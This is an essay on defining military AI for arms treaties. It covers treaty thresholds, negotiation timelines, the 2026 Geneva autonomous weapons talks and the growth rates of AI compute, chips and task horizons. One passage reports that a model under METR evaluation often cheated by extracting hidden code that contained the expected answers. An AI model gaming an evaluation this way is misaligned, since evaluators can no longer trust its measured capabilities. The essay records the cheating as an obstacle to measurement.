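# AI progress and the pace of arms treaties: can a fixed definition of military AI last?

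## How weapons rules draw their lines, and why AI is hard to define

Arms treaties limit the weapons that states build, hold or use, so each treaty must define what it limits. Negotiators have often based that definition on a number, such as a missile's range or a warship's tonnage. Governments and researchers now discuss limits on military AI, which includes AI used for logistics and target identification as well as autonomous weapons. AI models and chips change within months, while a treaty can take years to negotiate, so a number used to define military AI may be out of date by the time the treaty takes effect.

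A parameter definition covers a thing when a measured quantity passes a stated threshold. A functional definition covers a thing based on what it does or how people use it, whatever its technical specifications. Whether a fixed definition of military AI can last depends partly on whether the treaty needs a numerical threshold at all and, if it does, on what the threshold measures and who can revise it.

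### A line drawn by a number

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, used a classic parameter definition. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty text, published by the Reagan Library (1987), divides these missiles into two groups at 1,000 kilometres and sets a separate deadline for destroying each group. The ban covered both nuclear and conventional missiles but not those launched from ships or aircraft, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017).

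A range limit depends on how range is measured, so the negotiators wrote a rule for each kind of missile. A new ballistic missile's range was the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it. A new cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. The negotiators listed existing missiles by name instead of measuring them, among them the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20, so even this model case is partly a list.

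The INF band's upper limit, 5,500 kilometres, was where the intercontinental class began, and it came from geography. The SALT II treaty of 1979 defined intercontinental missiles as those with ranges above 5,500 kilometres because that was the shortest distance between the continental territories of the United States and the Soviet Union (*United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, American Presidency Project).

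### Why negotiators like numbers, and what a number assumes

States are more likely to keep to limits that are clear. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study of historical cases by the Washington think tank CNAS, treats clarity as essential and warns that ambiguous agreements can gradually lead to widespread use of the weapon. A numerical limit is clear because it means the same thing to both sides. It also makes bargaining easier, because two governments that want different limits can settle on a figure in between, which is hard to do with a principle.

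The CNAS study's own examples of clear lines, the bans on poison gas and on blinding lasers, don't depend on numbers, so clarity can't be the only appeal of a numerical limit. A number can also be checked. Under the INF Treaty, each side could carry out 20 inspections a year at the other's missile sites for the first three years, with the quota falling in stages to ten, and could keep permanent monitors at the gates of one plant in Utah and one in Votkinsk, Russia. The banned SS-20 looked identical from the outside to the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts that inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

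Negotiators who want a rule they can verify may regulate a stand-in for what worries them. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, although the concern was the nuclear warheads that some of the missiles carried, because a rule against only nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to verify. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, offer this as a precedent for AI.

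A stand-in works as long as the quantity it measures tracks the danger, as missile range did. The SS-20 could fly 5,000 kilometres, far enough to reach Western Europe, North Africa, the Middle East and most of Asia, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Better guidance might make a 400-kilometre missile more accurate, but it would not let the missile reach a city 2,000 kilometres away. The range band set in 1987 still had the same meaning three decades later, when US State Department reports from 2014 to 2018 accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile whose range allegedly fell inside it.

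The treaty's technical line never matched the danger perfectly, because it allowed ship-launched missiles that could threaten the same city from the same distance as the banned ones. Some technical lines have failed quickly. Before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas released from projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which, Lamberth and Scharre point out, the wording technically permitted. The gas rule contained no number, but it too assumed that one technical feature would continue to identify the danger.

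### A line drawn by what a weapon does

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines them by function. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it "can select and engage targets" without further operator input. The definition sets no minimum speed, weight or computing power.

This lets the definition cover different generations of technology. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discusses two examples. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radar emitters by the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition. On the reported facts, so does the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed some thirty years later, in February 2025, and that can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets.

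The drawback is uncertainty about borderline cases. The American company Anduril sells drones, the Altius 600 and 700, that can reportedly carry out an entire mission on their own. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to strike. The Altius therefore looks like an autonomous weapon if judged by its capabilities, but a semi-autonomous one if judged by how operators reportedly use it. An inspector could not tell which it is by looking at the drone, because the difference lies in its software and its operators' orders. Lamberth and Scharre note that a state could simply install different software once the inspectors had left.

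Drafters of a functional definition therefore have to choose whether to define a weapon by its purpose or by its capability. The international ban on blinding lasers uses purpose. It prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre count the ban as a success so far. The wording may be only part of the reason, because, as CNAS points out, the ban still allows lasers that dazzle temporarily, so armies give up little. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the drafters chose capability. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates in September 2026 that their working description was "framed in terms of capability" and did not depend on the purpose of the design.

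### What a rule on AI could count

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running it on large amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the results improve. The finished model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed for computer graphics.

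The unit of this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days and each chip performs a thousand trillion operations (10<sup>15</sup>) every second. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is

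10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 2.6 million ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the true figure would be lower. A chip's speed, measured in operations per second, is also easy to confuse with the total number of operations in a training run. A limit on chip speed does not cap that total, because a developer with slower chips can use more of them or run them for longer.

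Inference compute is the computing power a trained model uses to do a task, such as answering a question or finding a vehicle in a photograph. Each use generally takes far less computing than training did. Lamberth and Scharre concluded from this in 2023 that training is the best point at which to control AI through computing power, and that this control weakens once a model exists and copies can spread. Total inference compute can still be large, because it grows with the number of users and with how long the model works on each task.

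None of these quantities distinguishes a military model or chip from a civilian one. A chip multiplies numbers the same way for a hospital as for an air force. A model that picks out lorries in traffic camera footage can be adapted to pick them out in a supply convoy. This overlap between civilian and military uses, known as dual use, is unusually extensive in AI. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a public dispute over several issues, including the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Claude is a general-purpose model that Anthropic sells to businesses and consumers.

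Missile negotiators had a much milder version of this problem. Some research rockets resembled the missiles they were banning, so they allowed each side up to 35 launchers for such rockets at specified sites. A similar exception for civilian AI is hard to imagine, because civilian AI makes up most of the field. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and write that banning all of it would be like 19th-century states renouncing industrialization. They add that the term "AI" is fuzzy, so states would argue over which software even a flat ban covered.

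One option is to define military AI by its user. Fujimoto and Benz, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, define military AI systems as those that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. This definition is easy to state and will not become outdated as chips improve. But it puts a program that schedules truck repairs in the same class as one that picks targets, and the same software becomes or stops being military AI when the customer changes. Because of these problems, the definition could only be a starting point for a treaty.

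Fujimoto and Benz also identify the deeper obstacle to verification. Nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could check independently, and no comparable instrument exists for detecting what harm an AI system might do. This seems right about the behaviour of models, but it is less true of physical objects such as the chips they run on and the weapons that carry them. It may be possible to observe or track large collections of chips, and the weapons have a size, a weight and a payload. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small AI-guided drones could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI, so that inspectors would not have to judge the software.

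A treaty could set numerical limits, but they involve a trade-off. A drone's weight is stable and easy to check, but it is no guide to the AI inside, and limiting it would also catch harmless designs. Chip speed and training compute are closer to what makes AI powerful, but they are among the fastest-changing parts of the technology.

### Who can change the rule

An outdated number in a rule matters less when it is easy to replace. The evidence comes from three kinds of rule, which differ considerably in who can revise them.

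Once a treaty enters into force, it binds the states that have accepted it, and changing it requires their consent. Either party to the INF Treaty could propose an amendment, but the other had to agree, and both countries then had to ratify the change, as they had the original treaty. Consent is harder to get in larger bodies. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a few objectors can block a decision that most members want, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

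A political commitment is a public promise between states without legal force. One example is the Missile Technology Control Regime, through which governments restrict exports of certain classes of missile. The participating governments can reword such a promise without ratification, and any of them can drop it without breaking a treaty. Lamberth and Scharre reviewed historical cases and found that legal status has made little difference to whether arms control succeeds, and that the fear of an opponent responding in kind has mattered much more. If they are right, states might give up some legal force in exchange for quicker revision and lose less than one would expect.

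An export regulation is one country's law on what companies may sell abroad. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, including chips made abroad with American equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the thresholds in these rules and can change them without any other government's agreement. Other national rules can also change quickly. A 2026 White House memorandum, for example, gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09.

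The chip rules are the best-documented case of a government trying to maintain a numerical threshold for AI, but they are an imperfect guide to a treaty. They restrict sellers, not the American military's own use of chips, and China never had to agree to the threshold. Technology would change under a treaty too, and each revision of its threshold would need the consent of the states whose weapons it limits.

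## How long arms treaties take, and where the autonomous weapons talks stand

Some arms treaties have taken a decade or more, while others went from the first meeting to entry into force in less than three years. The typical time depends a good deal on when one starts counting. A common argument against an AI treaty is that arms treaties often take at least a decade, by which time the technology will have moved on.

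### Three intervals and eleven treaties

The total wait before a treaty binds anyone has two stages. The first runs from the first formal mandate or talks to an agreed text, and the second from the agreed text to entry into force. The table counts from the start of the effort that produced the text. A text counts as agreed when two governments signed it, or when a conference or the UN General Assembly adopted it. For unfinished cases, the table counts time up to December 2026.

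| Treaty | Mandate or talks | Text agreed | Entry into force | Start to text | Text to force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (spread of nuclear weapons) | Nov 1965 | June 1968 | Mar 1970 | 2y 7m | 1y 9m | 4y 4m |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mar 1980 | Sept 1992 | Apr 1997 | 12y 6m | 4y 7m | 17y 1m |
| INF Treaty | Nov 1981 | Dec 1987 | June 1988 | 6y 1m | 6m | 6y 7m |
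| START I (US and Soviet long-range nuclear arms) | June 1982 | July 1991 | Dec 1994 | 9y 1m | 3y 5m | 12y 6m |
| Test-ban treaty (all nuclear explosions) | Aug 1993 | Sept 1996 | Not in force | 3y 1m | Over 30y | Over 33y |
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers | Feb 1994 | Oct 1995 | July 1998 | 1y 8m | 2y 9m | 4y 5m |
| Fissile material treaty (plutonium and uranium for weapons) | Mar 1995 | None | None | Over 31y | None | Over 31y |
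| Landmine convention | Oct 1996 | Sept 1997 | Mar 1999 | 11m | 1y 6m | 2y 5m |
| Arms Trade Treaty (arms exports) | Dec 2006 | Apr 2013 | Dec 2014 | 6y 4m | 1y 8m | 8y |
| Cluster munition convention | Feb 2007 | May 2008 | Aug 2010 | 1y 3m | 2y 3m | 3y 6m |
| New START (successor to START I) | Apr 2009 | Apr 2010 | Feb 2011 | 1y | 10m | 1y 10m |

Ten of the eleven reached an agreed text. Their first stage took a median of 2 years 10 months, ranging from 11 months to 12 and a half years. Nine entered into force, and their second stage took a median of 1 year 9 months. The two stages together took those nine a median of 4 years 5 months, ranging from under two years to just over seventeen.

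These medians are too low because they leave out the failures. Counting the test-ban treaty and the fissile material treaty as slower than all the rest raises the median total to 6 years 7 months. Four of the eleven cases have then taken more than ten years, so it is fair to say that arms treaties "often" take a decade, but not that they usually do. Eleven well-known treaties are also a small, hand-picked sample.

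Moving the starting date earlier changes the result much more than moving it later. Counting from when states first formally took up the subject more than doubles the median time to an agreed text, to about 6 years 4 months, and raises the median total for the treaties in force to eight years. The longest case, the test ban, took almost 38 years to reach an agreed text. The earlier starting dates are October 1958 for nuclear testing, 1968 for chemical weapons, and December 1961 for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, when the General Assembly first called for such an agreement. For landmines and cluster munitions, the count starts with the earlier work inside the CCW, which began in 1994 for landmines and 2001 for cluster munitions.

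A stricter rule would count only from the date negotiators had a full mandate or resumed talks that had broken down. Those dates are March 1985 for INF and START I, February 1984 for chemical weapons and December 2009 for the Arms Trade Treaty. Using them lowers the medians by only a month or two. Much of the disagreement about how slow treaties are is therefore about whether to count the years of discussion before negotiation.

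*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, uses a larger collection of treaties, a database at Uppsala University in Sweden, to analyse 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. The paper covers oversight and doesn't measure negotiating times, so it can't settle the question of speed. It found that nearly 40 per cent of the agreements had no oversight. There were 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

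Verification may account for some of the time. The two agreements in the table that took longest, START I and the Chemical Weapons Convention, both set up elaborate on-site inspections, while the laser protocol set up none. A numerical threshold may therefore take longer to negotiate if inspectors are meant to check it.

Negotiators can keep adjusting a numerical threshold until they agree on the treaty's text. It then stays fixed while states ratify the treaty, and after entry into force until the parties amend it. On these figures, a threshold would typically be almost two years old when it first bound any state, and more than four and a half years old in a treaty as slow to enter into force as the Chemical Weapons Convention. It could be older still if the negotiators settled the number early and did not want to reopen it.

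### What made the fast treaties fast

New START is the quickest case in the table. Only two governments had to agree, and their negotiators could work from START I, whose definitions and inspection rules both sides had used for about fifteen years. They also had a deadline, START I's expiry in December 2009, which they missed by only four months. CNAS lists the number of countries an agreement needs among the main influences on whether arms control is feasible. But having few parties doesn't guarantee a quick treaty, since START I also had only two negotiating parties and took more than twelve years.

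The landmine and cluster munition conventions were quick despite having many parties. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a landmine ban that states had not yet negotiated. Countries frustrated by slow progress in the CCW took the work outside the UN process (NPR, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots' as fears over AI*, 2026). Austria supplied a draft, and states agreed on the text within eleven months, in what became known as the Ottawa Process.

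Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions in February 2007. Wan and colleagues identify four features that distinguish this Oslo Process from the CCW: states committed to a shared goal before negotiating, they worked to a two-year deadline, the rules allowed voting, and civil society groups took part alongside governments. The negotiators could also borrow from the landmine convention. They adopted the text without a vote, which suggests that voting rules can work simply by removing the veto.

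The drawback of this speed was that the main military powers stayed out. The United States, Russia and China did not sign the cluster munition convention, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons openly. Wan and colleagues argue that the convention has still made such use damaging to a country's reputation. The landmine convention offers some support for this. The United States never ratified it, but according to NPR, the country stopped deploying landmines over time and reduced its stockpiles.

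Voting also saved two treaties that were first negotiated under a consensus rule. In August 1996, India blocked the test-ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, the permanent negotiating body in Geneva. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it the following month. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, and the Assembly adopted it within days.

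The two treaties set different conditions for entry into force. The Arms Trade Treaty needed any 50 ratifications and was in force by the end of 2014. The test-ban treaty is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified. Drafters therefore have some control over how long a treaty takes to enter into force, though a treaty that can do so without the leading powers may never bind them.

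The blinding laser protocol doesn't fit this pattern. The CCW adopted it by consensus in 20 months, with the major powers taking part. This was probably possible because armies gave up little. CNAS treats a weapon's military value as the most important influence on whether states want to restrict it. Autonomous weapons are much harder to restrict because several governments regard them as very useful.

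### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

CCW members first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in November 2013, when they scheduled an informal meeting of experts for the following May. In December 2016 they created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all member states. The group first met in November 2017 and agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019.

The CCW holds a review conference every five years. The sixth, in December 2021, was the first real chance to turn this work into a decision to negotiate, but it ended without progress after eight years of effort. The Japan Times reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked any move towards legally binding measures.

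In 2023 the member states gave the experts the more definite task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Leaving that question open let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text. The group had ten days of formal meetings in each of the next three years, along with many informal consultations.

Support for negotiations grew as the text took shape. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. By August 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, including 66 CCW members.

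Diplomats quoted in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most countries supported. A senior diplomat said the US position had hardened in the previous six months. The United States also made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries to win support for its view of the text.

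The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair said its description of lethal autonomous weapons was meant to "withstand the test of time". According to the automatic United Nations transcript of a meeting the following week, most delegates praised the result but disagreed about its purpose. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute, and that another mandate merely to discuss would solve nothing. Panama's delegate proposed that the group meet for at most five days if it received a similar mandate again.

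Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions, said the weapons had big advantages, and wanted each state to decide for itself how humans would control them. India's delegate asked for enough time to deliberate, partly so that the rules could keep pace with the technology. The US delegate also wanted more time, and said the group had struggled to agree on a description partly because the technology was advancing so rapidly. The delegate said the group would need several more years and regular exchanges about what states were doing in practice.

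### The November 2026 conference

Three timetables had been proposed before the seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. One, from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, called for 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. Another, from Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, called for 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028.

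The United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) summarises the reasons given in the US working paper of 4 November. The United States argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly as technology and military practice changed, and would avoid creating one set of rules for countries that ratified a treaty and another for everyone else. It also maintained that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, and that nobody had shown them to be inherently indiscriminate.

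The United States proposed a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese account based on the conference documents. Schialer's plan would have produced a draft treaty a year before the American first version. If states had adopted that treaty in November 2028 and ratified it as slowly as the laser protocol, it would have entered into force in August 2031. On these schedules, the non-binding route would have saved little time at the start. It could still have been easier to update later, since states would not have had to ratify the changes.

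On 29 October, 163 countries in the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations on an instrument. Nine abstained, including China. Five voted against it: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning of the conference in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The member states never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

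*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. The details about who objected to what are less certain than the outcome, because much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors and Løvold's newsletter is published by a group that campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed text, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".

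On Friday the supporters began to make concessions. Their proposed treaty became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday they offered to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. The head of its delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three the proposal used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

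The final decision gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument by consensus. They will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the member states in 2028. Their report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group can recommend only what every member accepts, so Russia or the United States can still prevent a binding outcome.

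Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", Jurist reports, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable. The experts may now draft a whole instrument, when before they could only collect elements for one. But thirteen years after the first mandate, they still lack permission to negotiate a treaty, so on the stricter way of counting, the time taken to reach one is still zero.

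### Politics as the bottleneck

"Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said of the talks, adding that diplomats are very slow (quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). But the United States and Russia don't want binding rules, and more meeting days would not change that, so one can argue that slow diplomacy has little to do with the delay.

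The history of the INF Treaty supports this reply. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated from 1981 to 1983 without reaching agreement, and the Soviet side walked out. Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power, and produced a treaty in 33 months. There were still two parties, and each could still refuse any text, but the Soviet leadership had changed. The laser protocol also supports the reply, because it passed quickly under the same consensus practice that now delays the autonomous weapons talks.

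Politics also explains the worst case in the table, the fissile material treaty. States agreed on a negotiating mandate in 1995 but then tied the talks to other disputes. Since 2009 Pakistan has blocked the talks, arguing that a halt to production would leave India with a larger stockpile.

But procedure determines how much opposition it takes to stop the other states. In the October vote, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than thirty to one. That was an easy win under the General Assembly's rules, but the same few opponents would have blocked it under the CCW's consensus practice. The test-ban treaty and the Arms Trade Treaty both reached an agreed text only because their supporters could move to another forum. States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, and Wan and colleagues urge them to start an Oslo-style process.

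They would gain a treaty text, probably within a year or two of starting if the landmine and cluster munition cases are a guide. The countries that build the most advanced autonomous weapons would not take part, at least at first. So the objection is right that the leading military powers won't accept limits, but mostly wrong that everyone else has to wait for them.

It also treats political opposition as fixed, when delay may increase it. In historical research that CNAS reviews, the legal scholar Sean Watts found that weapons tend to be hard to regulate once armed forces have deployed them widely. Each year of talks gives armies more time to build autonomous weapons into their plans, and a government that might have accepted a limit in 2021 could decide in 2028 that it would have to give up too much.

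Political delay is harder for drafters to plan for than procedural delay. Ratification times vary within a range, so a drafter could choose a threshold that allows for two or three years of growth. Nobody can forecast a change of leadership in Moscow or Washington in the same way. A threshold agreed in the current talks might enter into force in 2031 or wait for decades, as the test-ban treaty has.

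## How fast AI models, chips and military use change

If a treaty threshold takes several years to come into effect, how outdated it is by then depends on how fast the quantity it measures changes. In AI, these rates differ widely. The amount of computing behind leading models has grown about fivefold a year, while a single chip's performance takes almost a year and a half to double. A major new weapon can take more than a decade to reach the troops.

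Researchers publish some of these rates as yearly growth and others as doubling times. A quantity that grows by a factor *g* each year doubles every 12 ÷ log<sub>2</sub> *g* months. For fivefold growth, log<sub>2</sub> 5 is about 2.32, so the doubling time is about 5.2 months.

### Training compute

Training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown 5× a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of models and chips. The 90 per cent confidence interval is 4× to 6× a year, which means compute doubles about every 4.6 to 6 months.

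Few developers publish their training compute, so researchers estimate it from a model's size and the amount of data used to train it, or from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. They plot the estimates against release dates and fit an exponential trend. The growth rate is less precise when the trend covers a short period. In Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, the training compute of notable models grew 4.1× a year from 2010 to May 2024, with an interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. For the period after February 2022, the estimate was 4.4× a year, with an interval of 1.5× to 11.8×.

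That makes it hard to tell whether growth has slowed recently. In September 2026 Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the record had kept growing at 5× a year, it would have passed 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by then. Perhaps growth slowed, or companies ran larger training runs that outsiders couldn't measure. Newer models also don't always use more compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes an analysis of why OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

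Growth in training compute may also slow. Part of it has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI found were lengthening by 1.4× a year. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. Leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that within a few years they may hold so much of the total that their growth will depend on chip production. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter still doubles every nine months, but that growth of 2.5× a year is half the yearly factor for training compute.

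### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers also need less computation over time to reach a given result. If one model takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to reach a certain test score, and a model trained a year later reaches it with 10<sup>24</sup>, algorithmic efficiency has grown 10×.

The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, which means it halves every 3.6 months. But the 80 per cent interval for that factor runs from 2 to 50, so the halving time could be as long as a year or as short as two months.

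One way to estimate the rate is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. These lines are often based on only a handful of models, and a few have produced absurd results, such as 30,000× a year. The other way is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, performance and time across many systems. This uses more data, but it can go wrong if, for example, researchers assume that every company's methods are equally good at any given date.

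The published figures also measure different things. The older *Algorithmic progress in language models*, from Epoch AI, found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or 2.8× a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3× a year from the cost of running models, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked only at the model that had reached each level with the least compute so far. This measures how quickly a latecomer can match an existing capability, which is arguably a treaty drafter's main worry, but the estimate depends on the author's own weighting of the levels.

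Better training data and distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, may each account for much of the gain. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. Some innovations also help more in larger training runs. In one comparison that Epoch AI discusses, switching from an older design to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and by a factor of 26 at thirty times that scale.

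The central figures are 5× a year for compute and 10× a year for efficiency, which multiply to 50× a year in what researchers call effective compute. A developer who stops scaling up would probably gain less than that, because some of the measured efficiency gain came from scaling.

### Chips and what they cost

Chips improve much more slowly than models. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the specifications of chips that NVIDIA, the market leader, released between the mid-2000s and 2025. For calculations with 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, performance doubled every 1.43 years, or grew 1.62× a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) covers more manufacturers and gives almost the same rate, 1.6× a year since 2015.

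How fast chips improve depends on which specification one tracks. Memory size and the speed of moving data in and out of memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, or about 1.23× a year. Companies have also raised speeds by using shorter, less precise numbers, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that a popular measure of progress that mixes number formats gives nearly twice their rate. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so little is left to gain this way.

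A government or company with a fixed budget cares more about performance per dollar. Epoch AI measures this by dividing the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Since 2023 this ratio has grown by 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent, so it doubles about every 1.7 years. Since the early 2010s, it has doubled every 2.5 years. But recent growth was uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

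Chip specifications also don't reflect improvements in how people use the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6× in the year to November 2026, while the computing capacity of its chips grew 2.6×. This implies that each unit of computing did about 1.8 times as much useful work as a year earlier.

### The length of tasks

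METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures what models can do by how long the same work takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and takes the average of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the human time for the task, *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>).

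Here *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the "time horizon", the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish two-hour tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that AI models' time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, or grown 3.6× a year. Counting only models since 2023, it doubled every 131 days, or 6.9× a year, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. Since 2024 it doubled every 89 days, or about 17× a year. The 131-day figure is the safest to use, because the 89-day figure covers a short period and few models. Progress did speed up, though. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that scores on a separate index,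 which combines many tests, had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before.

The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent, but individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doublings also aren't all equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) showed that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

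By mid-2026 the best models were almost too capable for METR's test to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

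METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities still followed an exponential trend, but models did worse on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful.

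### Releases, and one year of change

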